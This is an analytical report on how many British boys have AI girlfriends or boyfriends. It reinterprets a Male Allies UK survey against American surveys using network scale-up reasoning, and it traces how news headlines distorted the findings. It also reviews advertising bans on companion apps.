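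Bernard's team tried to measure a milder kind of clustering after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They estimated that the average American knew about 290 people (Plotz, 2001, *Life's Odds and Sept. 11*). The attacks had killed about 6,000 people, by the count at the time, so the victims would have had about 1.8 million acquaintances if none overlapped. But many victims worked together and knew the same people, so the team cut the estimate to 1.1 million. The same overlap among boys would raise the estimate for ten peers from 2.2% to about 3.3%. Plotz called the adjustment "admittedly fuzzy", and nobody knows whether boys with AI partners cluster more or less than office workers.

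The model's estimate could be too low or too high, depending on how popular boys with AI partners are. Maghsoudi, Baneshi and colleagues (2014), in *Network Scale-Up Correction Factors for Population Size Estimation*, warned that a hidden group with few acquaintances will seem smaller than it is. Boys who turn to an AI partner because they are lonely would fit that description. But Pape (2012), in *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use*, cites a Scottish study in which pupils who drank or took drugs were named as friends by more of their schoolmates. If boys with AI partners were also more popular, more boys would know about each case, and the true prevalence would be lower than the estimate.

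### What would make it lower

Some boys are open about it. Mowbray describes a 13-year-old she calls Simon, who at home time showed other pupils his sexually explicit chats with several AI girlfriends. One child told their parents, who told the school. Such a story can spread through every year group. If 100 of the 500 boys in a school heard about Simon, 20% would truthfully say they knew someone with an AI girlfriend, even if he were the only boy who had one, which is 0.2%.

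Rumour and boasting have a similar effect, except that the AI partner may not exist. A boy might invent an AI girlfriend for a laugh, or classmates might say he has one as an insult. Feehan and Salganik (2014) point out in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* that such false reports push estimates up, and that earlier researchers had apparently overlooked them. The formula works the same way whether the rumours are true or false. If no boy in Britain had an AI partner, but each boy knew ten others and had a 1 in 45 chance of wrongly believing that any one of them did, about 20% would still say they knew someone who did.

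There is some evidence that teenagers overestimate how common risky behaviour is. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Perceived Smoking Prevalence* notes that in studies of schools, pupils' estimates of how many of their peers smoke are typically twice the self-reported rate. Pape thinks researchers have exaggerated this tendency. People may understate their own drinking and drug use, which makes guesses about others look too high, and several studies found that many young people guess too low. In a Norwegian survey, 38% of 15- and 16-year-olds did not know whether about half of their age group had used cannabis. These studies asked about whole groups of peers, which is harder than recalling one friend, but they suggest that many boys would be guessing about AI partners too.

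The question's wording is another weakness, because "someone" need not be a boy or aged 12 to 16. Ella's example was a girl in her class. A boy might also have been thinking of an older brother, or a man he knows only from online games. Online acquaintances can raise *k* well beyond the size of a class, and if each boy has heard about the private lives of 100 people, the estimate is 0.2%, as the bottom row of the table shows. If half of the roughly 204 boys who said yes were thinking only of people who weren't boys their own age, the estimate for ten peers would fall to about 1%.

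"Knowing someone" can also include a friend's cousin. After the 2001 attacks, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they or a friend or relative knew someone who was injured or killed. According to Plotz, 20% said yes, although Bernard's team estimated that fewer than one American in 200 knew one of the dead personally. Pew also asked about the injured, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of such a large gap must come from counting friends of friends.

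These errors can cancel out. If boys with AI partners told only half of their friends, and half of the yes answers came from false rumours, the estimate for ten peers would be about 2.1%, almost unchanged. Different guesses about secrecy and rumour would give a different estimate. Still, a prevalence close to 20% would require either near-total secrecy or extreme clustering. A figure in the low single digits, or below 1%, fits the survey under much less extreme assumptions.

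### The network scale-up method

Researchers have spent decades trying to turn questions about acquaintances into reliable counts. Bernard and his colleagues were in Mexico soon after the 1985 earthquake and wanted to estimate how many people had died, so one of them asked people around Mexico City how many of the dead they had known. This approach became the *network scale-up method*, which researchers have since used to estimate the numbers of people who inject drugs, sex workers and children who have gone to hospital after choking.

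The method starts by asking people how many cases they know of, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what they know. Neergaard and colleagues interviewed Wayne Denley, a Louisiana man who kept a list with his wife of people they knew who had caught COVID-19. By November 2020 it included nine deaths. If asked only whether he knew anyone who had died, he would have given the same answer as someone who knew one person who had. Counts also help to detect clustering. If a few boys each knew five people with AI partners and everyone else knew none, the random model would clearly be wrong.

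A scale-up survey must then find out how many people each respondent knows in total. In Feehan and Salganik's example, the respondents have 100,000 acquaintances between them and report that 5,000 of those acquaintances inject drugs. Treating the acquaintances as a sample of the population gives an estimate that 5% of the population injects drugs.

This works only if every respondent uses the same definition of an acquaintance. *Estimating the prevalence alcohol use disorder and relapse risks in Kermanshah Province*, an Iranian study, counted only people whom the respondent knew by name and face, could easily contact, and had been in touch with during the past year. Few people could say how many such acquaintances they have, so researchers usually estimate the number by asking about groups of known size. A Japanese study, *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men*, used firefighters.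 A person who knows twice as many firefighters as average probably knows about twice as many people.

First names would suit a survey of boys, since a boy nearly always knows his friends' names. Suppose 5% of British boys aged 12 to 16 have a name on a chosen list, and the average respondent knows four of them. He then knows about 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 boys of that age. The 1,018 boys in the survey would have about 81,000 acquaintances between them, counting each acquaintance once for every respondent who knows him. If they reported 400 cases of AI partners among those acquaintances, the estimate would be 400 ÷ 81,000, or about 0.5% of boys.

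That figure still needs a correction for secrecy. Feehan and Salganik start from the fact that the number of reports people make must equal the number of reports made about others. If boys make 400 reports, and each boy with an AI partner is the subject of ten on average, there are 40 such boys. To find that average, researchers have to interview boys who have AI partners and ask, for example, how many boys called Jack they know and how many of those Jacks know about the AI girlfriend. This corrects for secrecy, clustering and popularity together, but false rumours would still inflate the result. It also takes a lot of work to find boys who will admit to having an AI partner.

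The method's record is mixed. Killworth, McCarty and colleagues (1998), in *Estimation of Seroprevalence, Rape, and Homelessness in the United States*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how many people they knew in 29 groups of known size and three of unknown size. They estimated that 800,000 people had HIV, give or take 43,000, which agreed closely with medical estimates. Their figures for homeless people (526,000) and for women raped in the previous year were also well within the range of published estimates. But if only about half of relatives know that a person has HIV, a simple count of acquaintances should come out too low, so some other error may have made up the difference in the HIV estimate.

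Faulty memory is one possible source of error, because people tend to overcount small groups and undercount large ones. When researchers test the scale-up method on groups of known size, the estimates are often well off, according to Laga and colleagues. In 2010 the World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme classed the method as "under-development". AI partners are probably rare, so a scale-up survey of boys might well overestimate how many have one. It would still have a good chance of telling 2% from 20%, which the question in *Boys and Bots* cannot do.

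A full scale-up survey would not have fitted into 11 questions, since simulations suggest that the estimates become reliable with more than 20 groups of known size. But Research Without Barriers could have learned a good deal by asking the boys who said yes two short follow-up questions: "How many boys of your age do you know who have an AI partner?" and "Did they tell you themselves?"

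## What other surveys say about teenagers and AI companions

An American survey about six months earlier produced almost the same result as the British one. In summer 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital-rights non-profit, surveyed 1,030 high-school students, and 19% said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI. Like the British 20%, this figure can't show how many teenagers have an AI partner. Surveys that ask teenagers about themselves are a better guide, and the most useful of them puts "romantic or flirtatious" use at 8%.

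### The closest parallel

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the American results. The survey ran online from June to August 2025 and used quotas and weighting to match its sample to students in the last four years of school, who are usually 14 to 18. It defined "back-and-forth conversations" with AI as exchanges with interactive systems, most often chatbots, in or out of school. The definition therefore included conversations with ChatGPT as well as with companion apps.

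Students said whether they or a friend had used AI for each of ten purposes during the 2024/25 school year. Learning about topics beyond their lessons was the most common purpose, at 66%. Using AI as a friend or companion was at 42%, and having a romantic relationship with it was the least common, at 19%.

The report uses "they or a friend of theirs" for romance, but other accounts of the survey loosen the wording. The Center for Democracy and Technology's press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, uses "they or someone they know", and the headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) makes the same change. The distinction may be deliberate, because the report uses "they or someone they know" for a different question. It matters because a student might know the habits of 30 classmates but call only five of them friends.

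The 19% and the 20% each have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so they are effectively equal, but they measure slightly different things. The Americans were about two years older, included girls, and could say yes because of their own experience. They were also asked about a whole school year, while the British boys were asked about someone with an AI partner now. These differences, except perhaps the inclusion of girls, should raise the American figure, while the narrower word "friend" in the American question should lower it. The agreement makes it less likely that the British result was a fluke of one panel, but it doesn't rule out faults that both surveys share.

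One pattern in the American data looks like the result of some students saying yes to most questions. Among students who said their school used AI in few ways or none, 9% reported that they or a friend had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 32% of those who said their school used it in many ways. The share who had heard of a deepfake (a realistic AI fake) of someone at their school also rose, from 16% to 61%. Laird and colleagues present this as a link between AI in schools and risks to students. That may be right, since students who use AI more have more chances to use it for romance. But students who say yes to most questions would report both many school uses and a romantic relationship, which would create the same pattern.

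### Teenagers on their own use

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on children's media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about themselves (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*). The research organisation NORC ran the survey from 30 April to 14 May 2025, recruiting 719 of the teenagers through a panel of randomly chosen households and 341 through an opt-in panel. The random part makes this a better sample than most, although its overall response rate was only about 10%.

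The survey's most quoted result is that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. About half (52%) did so at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily. Another question asked how they used or viewed AI companions and let them choose several answers:

| Use or view of AI companions | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| A tool or program | 46% |
| Any social or relationship use | 33% |
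| Practising conversation or social skills | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| A friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

The 8% represents about 85 teenagers. NORC gives the survey's overall margin of error, allowing for weighting, as 4.2 points. For a figure of 8%, the equivalent margin is about 2.3 points, so the true share of American teenagers who would give this answer is probably between 6% and 10%.

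"Romantic or flirtatious interactions" covers more than having an AI partner. It could include a boy who flirted once with a Character.AI pirate to see what it would say, as well as John from Kent, who messaged his AI girlfriend regularly. The 8% is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the share with an AI partner, although Robb and Mann caution that teenagers may under-report behaviour they see as a problem. Because so few teenagers chose this answer, it is also among those that joke responses could distort most. NORC removed 11 interviews for rushing, skipping questions or giving the same answer throughout, but these checks would miss teenagers who gave joke answers without doing any of those things.

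### Newer surveys

Several larger or later surveys cover companionship, but they are less useful on romance. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, by Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) at the Digital Wellness Lab of Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. Only teenagers who had already used a chatbot could take part. About 30% of the Americans said they often or almost always used chatbots for social purposes such as companionship, compared with 34% of the Brazilians and about 14% of the French.

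The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) also published its questionnaire, in which it tells respondents that the survey contains attention checks and that anyone who fails them will not be paid. Male Allies UK has not said whether its survey had attention checks.

The polling company Gallup worked with the same lab on a much bigger study. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes online surveys of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, though the Russian newspaper Век's *Исследование* (2026) gives the number as 15,925. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 82% had used it to look something up and 68% had asked it for advice. Gault's article first says that 33% "had an AI companion" and later that 33% used AI as one. The second is a weaker claim, because a person can use ChatGPT for company on a single evening without having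 a lasting companion.

Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, published a similar result in September 2026. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults in its 11-country survey said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those with a companion said it was easier to confide in the AI than in some of the people close to them.

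Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is the best recent source on general use. The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026, and 67% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The survey covered seven uses of AI, from entertainment to discussing feelings, but not romance. Bickham and colleagues compare boys with girls on nine uses, which also leave out romance. The 8% from spring 2025 is therefore still the most useful direct figure on romance.

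| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues, June–August 2025 | 1,030 US students, roughly 14–18 | They or a friend had a romantic relationship with AI | 19% |
| As above | As above | They or a friend used AI as a friend or companion | 42% |
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| As above | As above | Use AI companions for romance or flirting | 8% |
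| Bickham and colleagues, November–December 2025 | US chatbot users, 13–17 | Often use chatbots to socialise | About 30% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | Ever used a chatbot | 67% |
| Young Life, reported September 2026 | Young people in 11 countries | Have an AI companion | More than a third |
| Gallup, reported November 2026 | 15,925 people in 16 countries, 15–22 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

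Several of these results are close to a third, mostly by coincidence. The 30% figure covers only American teenagers who have used a chatbot. If about 73% have used one, that is about 22% of all American teenagers. Gallup's 33% includes 22-year-olds and countries with very different habits, and Young Life's figure also includes young adults.

### When ChatGPT counts as a companion

The number of companion users a survey finds depends heavily on whether it counts ChatGPT as a companion. Robb and Mann defined companions for their respondents as "digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. They added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but that the survey was not about homework helpers.

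This is sensible, because many people use general chatbots for company. But respondents as young as 13 had to separate using a chatbot for company from using it for other things, and some probably didn't. The report says that respondents may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT. Robb told Education Week (2025) that the 72% was high enough to make him wonder whether they had, though he thought the true number was still large.

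Later data suggest he was right to wonder. In March 2026, 71% of Americans aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot for any purpose, according to Common Sense Media, an average of about 73% for ages 13 to 17. If 72% had already used an AI companion a year earlier, nearly every teenager who had tried a chatbot would have used one for company. Yet in the 2026 survey, only 37% of children who used AI had ever discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Some teenagers may not think of Character.AI as a chatbot like ChatGPT, but that would explain only part of the discrepancy.

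The answers about how teenagers use companions suggest the same thing. Of all the teenagers, 33% chose at least one social use. Another 34% chose only "tool or program" or "other", so their use seems not to have been social. The rest of the 72%, about 5% of all the teenagers, chose no description, apparently because none fit their use. Even the 33% includes teenagers who only practised conversation, perhaps to prepare for talking to a real girl.

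Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for the survey, described companion use as "mainstream teen behavior". That is true of trying something that might count as a companion, but not of romance, which only about one in nine of the supposed companion users reported.

The same sensitivity to wording affects the 36% of boys in the British survey who at times prefer speaking to AI over friends and family. Several American questions come close to this one, with very different results:

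- A third of companion users had at least once chosen AI over a real person for a serious conversation, which is about 24% of all teenagers. Only 4% of users did so frequently.
- When asked whom they would turn to first about feelings or personal problems, 5% of Americans aged 9 to 17 chose a chatbot, 32% a friend and 56% a trusted adult.
- Among American teenagers who used chatbots daily, 65% agreed that talking to one was easier or more comfortable than talking to a real person. Among less frequent users, 36% did.

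The British 36% is quite believable if "at times" means once or twice, about something embarrassing. It would be far higher than the 5% suggests if it were taken as the share of boys who generally prefer AI to people.

### Boys and girls

The British survey left out girls, so it can't show whether AI partners are more common among boys. American surveys differ on whether boys use companions more. In one from spring 2025, 31% of boys and 25% of girls had never used an AI companion, so slightly more girls had used one. That 6-point difference could be due to chance, which could produce a gap of about 7 points with about 530 of each, allowing for weighting.

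The survey by Bickham and colleagues found American boys well ahead in every social use it compared:

| American chatbot users aged 13–17 | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots daily | 42% | 30% |
| Often role-play scenarios | 40% | 23% |
| Often socialise with them | 39% | 24% |
| Often express thoughts and feelings | 35% | 26% |
| Agree that chatbots can serve as a friend | 46% | 33% |

The two surveys can both be right if girls are as likely as boys to have tried a companion, but boys who use chatbots do so more often and for more purposes. Only chatbot users could take part in the second survey, so it can't show what share of all boys or girls use AI for company. Its "role-play" category also includes practising a conversation, so the 40% is not a measure of romantic role-play.

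Boys' motives may also differ from girls'. In the survey by Robb and Mann, 37% of boys who used companions did so because it was entertaining, compared with 24% of girls. Among the same users, 45% of girls and 34% of boys had used social skills from those conversations in real life. The finding about entertainment fits the boy who makes an AI girlfriend "as a laugh", though John's case shows that such use can turn into something else.

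These findings may not hold in Britain. Bickham and colleagues found nearly all of their statistically significant differences between boys and girls in the United States, not in Brazil or France. If British teenagers are more like French teenagers than American ones, a survey of British girls might also have produced a figure of about 20%.

### The 85% against direct measures

The 85% may count only boys who had talked to a chatbot, or it may also include those who knew someone who had. Direct measures of chatbot use help to show which. Two months after the British survey, 58% of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, as had 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. At those rates, about 70% of a group with the same ages as the British boys would have used one. In the earlier survey of American high-school students, 676 of the 1,030 (66%) had themselves had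 a back-and-forth conversation with AI.

If 85% of British boys had used a chatbot, they would be about 15 points ahead of American children of the same age. That is possible, but Gallup's results don't suggest that the British are keener on AI than Americans. Only 20% of young people in Britain, the United States and Canada used AI at least once a day, the lowest level in the study, according to Gault, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of those in the three countries had used it no more than a few times in the past month. The comparison with the boys is loose because Gallup's respondents were older and were asked about recent use.

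The weaker wording fits better. If about 70% of British boys had used a chatbot and half of the others knew a user, the total would be 70% plus 15%, or 85%. Even 85% is oddly low, unless some boys thought the question was only about companions. Either way, about 70% is a better estimate than 85% for the share of British boys who have themselves talked to a chatbot.

### The 20% against the 8%

The formula from the previous section links the share of boys who know someone with an AI partner to the share who have one. It can also run the other way. If 8% of British boys had an AI partner and 20% knew someone who did, the number of peers whose habits each boy knows about would be

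k = ln(0.80) ÷ ln(0.92) ≈ 2.7

Fewer than three peers is implausibly low for a boy in a class of 22, since young adolescents in the studies of friendship named between 5 and 28 friends. Using the ends of the margin of error changes the estimate only slightly, to about two peers at 10% and between three and four at 6%. If boys knew the habits of ten peers and 8% had an AI partner, about 57% should have said yes in the British survey, but only 20% did.

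The problem gets worse if romance with chatbots is more common among boys than girls. Robb and Mann don't give separate figures for boys and girls on this question. If the ratio of boys to girls were the same as for socialising with chatbots (39% to 24%), an overall figure of 8% would mean about 10% of boys and 6% of girls.

The two American surveys allow a fairer test because they took place in the same country within a few months of each other. In the survey of high-school students, 42% said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. In the survey by Robb and Mann, 9% used a companion as a friend or best friend. These figures are consistent if the high-school students were each answering for themselves and about five friends, a reasonable number. The figures for romance were 19% and 8%, which are consistent only if the students were each answering for themselves and one or two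 friends.

Friends therefore seem to report much less AI romance than teenagers report about themselves. Secrecy is one explanation. Assuming ten close peers, the British 20% would be compatible with 8% if boys with AI partners told only about 28% of those peers. That is well below the 49% of relatives who knew in the HIV study, but a boy who expects mockery might tell only two or three friends.

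The other explanation is that the questions measure different things. A teenager who has flirted with a chatbot counts towards the 8%, but he and his friends might not call that a relationship, let alone call the chatbot his girlfriend. If half of the 8% had only flirted, 4% would have an AI partner. To produce the British 20%, each boy would then have to know the habits of between five and six peers, which matches the average number of friends in one of those studies.

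Together, the two American surveys give a similar result. If students answered for themselves and five friends, the 19% implies that about 3.6% had a romantic relationship with AI. This estimate is rough because "friend/companion" may cover more than "friend or best friend". If 15% of teenagers used AI as a "friend/companion", students would have been answering for fewer friends, and the romantic share would rise to about 6%.

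Britain may also differ from the United States. French chatbot users were less than half as likely as American ones to socialise often with chatbots. If the same gap separated British and American boys on AI romance, the American 8% would correspond to a little under 4% in Britain. Growth since spring 2025 would raise that figure.

The direct evidence therefore suggests that roughly 3% to 5% of boys have an AI partner, if that means something a boy or his friends would call a girlfriend or boyfriend. This is in the upper part of the range that the friendship studies suggested. Counting any flirting with a chatbot could raise the share to 8% or 10%. A share of 20% would require a rate of romantic use more than twice what American teenagers reported about themselves.

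## How news reports changed the finding

Most journalists who covered the survey correctly reported that 20% of boys know someone with an AI partner, but their headlines often suggested something else. Some articles also mixed in results from the company's earlier study, or treated boys' views on why AI relationships are appealing as proof that the boys wanted an AI partner.

### Two versions of the story

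Most of the later coverage resembles either Royle's *Fortune* article of 17 April or the *New York Post*'s story of 3 June. Royle wrote that 20% of boys know a peer who is "dating" a chatbot, and asked what this might do to boys' careers. Fike (2026) covered the survey for *Vice* the day after the *Post*'s story, in *Gen Alpha Boys Are Ditching Real Girls for AI Companions*, and quoted the *Post*'s expert. On 5 June, 김 (2026) summarised the *Post*'s story for the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* in *현실 연애보다 AI가 편해"…10대 남학생 4명 중 1명, 챗봇 선호*.

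The other version began with Mowbray, who wrote in the *Telegraph* on 25 May that one boy in five is either in a romantic relationship with an AI companion or knows of a boy his age who is. Jacobs, in *Teenage boys can create their own 'dream girlfriend'*, repeated this a day later, as did TBS Graduates' *Rise of AI 'girlfriends' among schoolboys raises concerns over safety, behaviour*. The Russian gaming site PlayGround used much the same wording, under a headline about "British scientists" sounding the alarm. The Chinese gaming site 3DM cited PlayGround as its source in *英国要没下一代了！研究称近五分之一英国男孩拥有“AI女友”* (2026).

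| Source | What 20% of boys said, according to the text | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Male Allies UK | They know someone with an AI "girlfriend" or "boyfriend" | 85% of boys have had a conversation with AI chatbots |
| Royle, 17 April | They know a peer who is "dating" a chatbot | Boys are choosing AI girlfriends over real ones |
| Mowbray, 25 May | They are in an AI romance, or know of a boy their age who is | The "terrifying rise" of schoolboys making AI girlfriends |
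| Jacobs, 26 May | They are in an AI romance, or know someone who is | Boys can create their own "dream girlfriend" |
| Fike, 4 June | They know a peer who is "actively" dating a chatbot | Boys are ditching real girls |
| 김, 5 June | They know a peer in a romance with a chatbot | One in four boys prefers chatbots |
| 3DM, 16 July | They have an AI girlfriend, or know a peer who uses such an app | Nearly a fifth of British boys have AI girlfriends |

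The Chinese headline is plainly wrong. It overstates the share of boys who have an AI partner by a factor of four to seven if the true share is 3% to 5%, as the American surveys suggest. It also makes the false claim that Britain is about to run out of children.

The *Fortune* and *Vice* headlines are harder to call false because they contain no percentage. But both describe boys giving up real girls for AI, and none of the published results shows how many boys have done that. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, and *Fortune* may have used more than one for its article. An aggregator's copy, QOSHE's *Teen boys are dating their AI chatbots* (2026), has a blunter headline.

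*Fortune* also warned in its headline that AI girlfriends could make boys unemployable. The claim came from academics Royle interviewed, not from the survey, and they were less gloomy than the headline. One of them, Raoul Kübler of ESSEC Business School, worried about boys' personal development but also thought that dating an AI might be "surprisingly good career preparation", because it would make them fluent with the technology.

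### The words the *Telegraph* added

Mowbray's "either in or knows of" differs from the claim in *Boys and Bots*, and the two figures probably can't both be exactly 20%. Suppose 20% of boys know someone with an AI partner and 4% have one themselves. If the boys with AI partners are no more likely than others to know someone else with one, about 23% of all boys either have an AI partner or know someone who does.

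Mowbray may have misread the result, or she may have had the original wording, which Male Allies UK shortened. The company seems to have done this in its headline about the 85%, which doesn't mention that the figure includes boys who only know a chatbot user. If the questionnaire also grouped boys who have AI partners with boys who only know someone who has one, the *Telegraph* was more accurate than the report.

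Letting boys answer for themselves as well as their peers hardly changes the estimate of how many have an AI partner. If each boy has ten peers, he is now reporting on 11 people, which lowers the estimate from 2.2% to 2.0%. But the new wording could mislead a hurried reader because the sentence now begins with boys who are in a relationship, and cutting off the end produces the Chinese headline.

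UnHerd, a British opinion site, left out the beginning instead, writing that one in five boys "knows of a male contemporary" in such a relationship. That is close to the company's wording, but "someone" in *Boys and Bots* could also be a girl or an older brother.

### How two studies became one

According to Mowbray, Male Allies UK had spoken to more than 1,000 boys in focus groups in 37 schools. The published method for the 2026 survey describes an online questionnaire and involves no schools. The 37 schools were part of the 2025 study, *Voice of the Boys*, as IBTimes UK's article about that study, *UK's AI Girlfriend Problem Worsens After Character.ai Controversy*, confirms. Even in that study, the percentages came from a paper survey, not the group discussions.

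The mistake was easy to make because both studies involved just over 1,000 boys of roughly the same ages. A reporter looking for details of the method in May would also probably have found only the 2025 report.

Mowbray may also have been partly right. She printed several remarks that appear in *Boys and Bots* and attributed them to boys at schools that took part in the research. Chambers told her that boys had said he would have used AI companions too if he had had them in his pocket at 14. One boy quoted in *Boys and Bots* says almost the same thing about being 13. This suggests that at least some of the report's quotations came from conversations with Chambers rather than from the online survey. If so, the company itself put remarks from schools next to percentages from the survey without labelling the source of either, and a reporter could reasonably have assumed that both came from the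 same place.

The focus groups then spread to other outlets. TBS Graduates put them in the line under its headline. 3DM repeated the 37 schools and added a new figure, writing that 53% of the boys found the online world more interesting and more meaningful than real life. This is a garbled result from 2025, when Chambers asked boys to compare the two worlds in three ways:

| Which do you find more… | Real world | Online world |
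|---|---|---|
| Rewarding | 47% | 53% |
| Engaging | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Interesting | 54% | 46% |

Male Allies UK therefore found a small majority for the online world on one measure, a small majority for the real world on another, and a tie on the third. "More interesting" is the opposite of what the boys answered. The 53% is so close to half that chance alone could produce it, even in a random sample of this size.

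IBTimes UK had already distorted a finding from the earlier study, reporting that over a third of boys were considering "an AI friend or girlfriend". Chambers had asked only about an AI friend. Of the boys asked, 31.5% answered "maybe", which is under a third, and about 45% answered either "maybe" or yes.

### The missing 58%

The result Royle called most shocking was that 58% said an AI relationship is easier because they can "control the conversation". Fike repeated the figure, and *Vice* put it directly under the headline. The figure is not in *Boys and Bots*, which lists only three reasons for AI relationships, at 54%, 50% and 49%.

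The figure is probably genuine, though. Just after the three reasons, Male Allies UK writes that the ability to "customise and control interactions" seems to be a major driver. The closest of the three reasons, deciding when to engage, is rather weak support for that statement. A fourth answer about controlling the conversation, more popular than the others, would explain it much better.

Journalists also seem to have had at least one other detail that the report lacks. A forum thread that Markoff started in late May quotes press coverage putting the share of boys who have made sexual images of friends at 9%. *Boys and Bots* gives only "almost 1 in 10". A press release or an earlier draft could have contained both details, though no such document has surfaced.

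Even if the 58% figure is real, it is unclear which boys it describes. It represents about 590 boys if all of them answered the question, but only about 118, or 12% of the sample, if the question was limited to those who knew someone with an AI partner. A boy can also think an AI girlfriend would be easier without wanting one.

Later writers lost this distinction. Gadget Review's *Teen Boys Choose AI Girlfriends Over Real Relationships* says that 58% of boys "prefer" digital relationships because they can control every conversation. Hypefresh's *Gen Alpha Boys Prefer AI Companions Over Human Relationships, Shocking Survey Reveals* opens with the stronger claim that most boys now prefer relationships with AI to relationships with people, but its next paragraph gives the share who favour talking to AI over family or friends as 36%. Hypefresh also credits all these figures to *Voice of the Boys*.

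Royle attributed the phrase "maximum control, zero rejection" to a professor she interviewed, and no boy is on record as having said it. IBTimes UK's *Teen Boys Turn to AI Girlfriends for 'Control'* then gave it as the reason young users prefer AI, in a discussion the site credited partly to "studies cited by Male Allies UK".

### Small words that disappeared

Other changes were smaller, but nearly all made the results more dramatic. The survey found that 36% of boys prefer speaking to AI "at times". UnHerd and Hypefresh left out "at times", which turned an occasional preference into a general one.

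The 26% figure changed more gradually, from a finding about chatbots in general to one about romance. In *Boys and Bots*, the 26% are boys who find the attention and connection they get from chatbots better than their real life. Fike compared a bot's attention with "an actual human relationship". 김 wrote about the attention of an AI partner, and the Korean headline combined the figure with a line about AI being more comfortable than real-life dating.

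News reports distorted the 85% figure the most. Mowbray gave it as "eight in 10 boys (85 per cent)", and Hypefresh as 80%. 3DM reported that 85% of the boys said using chatbots every day had become a habit, but the published results contain nothing about daily use.

### The American figures

The 19% from the American survey of high-school students changed in a similar but milder way. The press release first widened "a friend" to someone they know. MPR News, the news service of Minnesota Public Radio, then used the wider phrase in its headline and text.

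The headline is faithful to the press release, but it mentions students who have had an AI romance before those who know someone who has, as the *Telegraph* did. A reader who stops at the comma will think that one in five American high-school students has had a romantic relationship with AI. In the survey that asked teenagers about themselves, only 8% reported any romantic or flirtatious use.

Fike also misdescribed that second survey. She wrote that 52% of adolescents use chatbots monthly "for social reasons". That figure is the share who used AI companions at least a few times a month for any purpose. Only 33% of the teenagers reported any social use.

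### What reporters could have checked

Male Allies UK deserves some of the blame. Royle and Mowbray made the same claim as the headline of *Boys and Bots* when they wrote that 85% of boys had talked to a chatbot. Several of the looser claims about trends also resemble statements in *Boys and Bots*. Male Allies UK writes that AI is "increasingly being used to simulate romantic relationships" and that many boys "are shifting away from real-world interactions", although a single survey can't show either trend. Such statements could easily lead to a headline about boys choosing AI girlfriends over real ones.

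The published file dates from June, so the first reporters may have worked from a summary that lacked the methods page. Reporters who wrote in June or July had a better chance of finding the report, but several relied on other articles instead. The story reached 3DM's Chinese readers through at least one other news site, in another language.

Some problems were clear without reading the report. In Markoff's thread, another user pointed out that none of the *Telegraph*'s poll figures supported its argument on their own, and that there was no evidence that its case studies were typical. Mowbray also wrote that the research had "proved" the real-life impact of constant praise from chatbots. Her evidence was a remark by Chambers, who said the company had "heard of situations" in which a boy tried out his online chat on a real person, was rejected and lost his temper.

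## How companion apps work and why boys say they use them

Most of the reasons boys give for AI relationships match features that companies build into companion apps and advertise. In the 2026 survey, boys said these relationships came without expectations or pressure, let them decide when to engage, and were easier than dating. They also liked chatbots' instant replies and being able to ask questions without embarrassment. Loneliness and a lack of places to meet may help explain which boys turn to the apps, but there is less evidence for this.

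### The advertisement

One boy told Male Allies UK that he saw adverts for Candy AI every time he went on YouTube. Another said the ads promised to make him more popular and better at talking to girls. Simon, the 13-year-old who showed his chats to other pupils, learned about AI girlfriends from an online game, according to Mowbray. *Boys and Bots* describes boys' exposure to such advertising as high but gives no percentage.

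Britain's advertising watchdog, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), has banned ads for at least four apps of this kind:

| App | Where and when the ad appeared | Why the ASA banned it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Persona | A mobile game, July 2024 | Objectified women and sexualised a character who seemed under 18 |
| Dialogue | A mobile game and Tumblr, April 2025 | The same two reasons |
| SoulTalk | TikTok, January 2026 | Objectified women |
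| Candy AI | Facebook, May 2026 | Objectified women and showed them as submissive |

The ASA says the Dialogue ad featured a young-looking character who introduced herself as the viewer's AI girlfriend and promised to be there whether he was bored, sad or wanted to chat. In the Candy AI ad, a woman told viewers to create a girlfriend who "never ignores and always wants your attention", and to "control her". EverAI, the company behind the app, told the ASA that the phrase meant customising a character, and offered to change it to "control your experiences". UKTN (2026) reported the ban on 12 August.

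These rulings give boys limited protection. The ASA bans individual ads, not apps, and usually acts after a complaint. According to the ASA, the makers of AI Persona blamed a small outside marketing channel for their ad, and SoulTalk's company did not reply to the ASA. None of the four rulings was about whether children had seen the ad. The ASA came closer to that question in a case about sexually explicit ads for an app that sells novels. One of those ads had appeared between the levels of a free game rated 4+, which the ASA thought likely to appeal to children.

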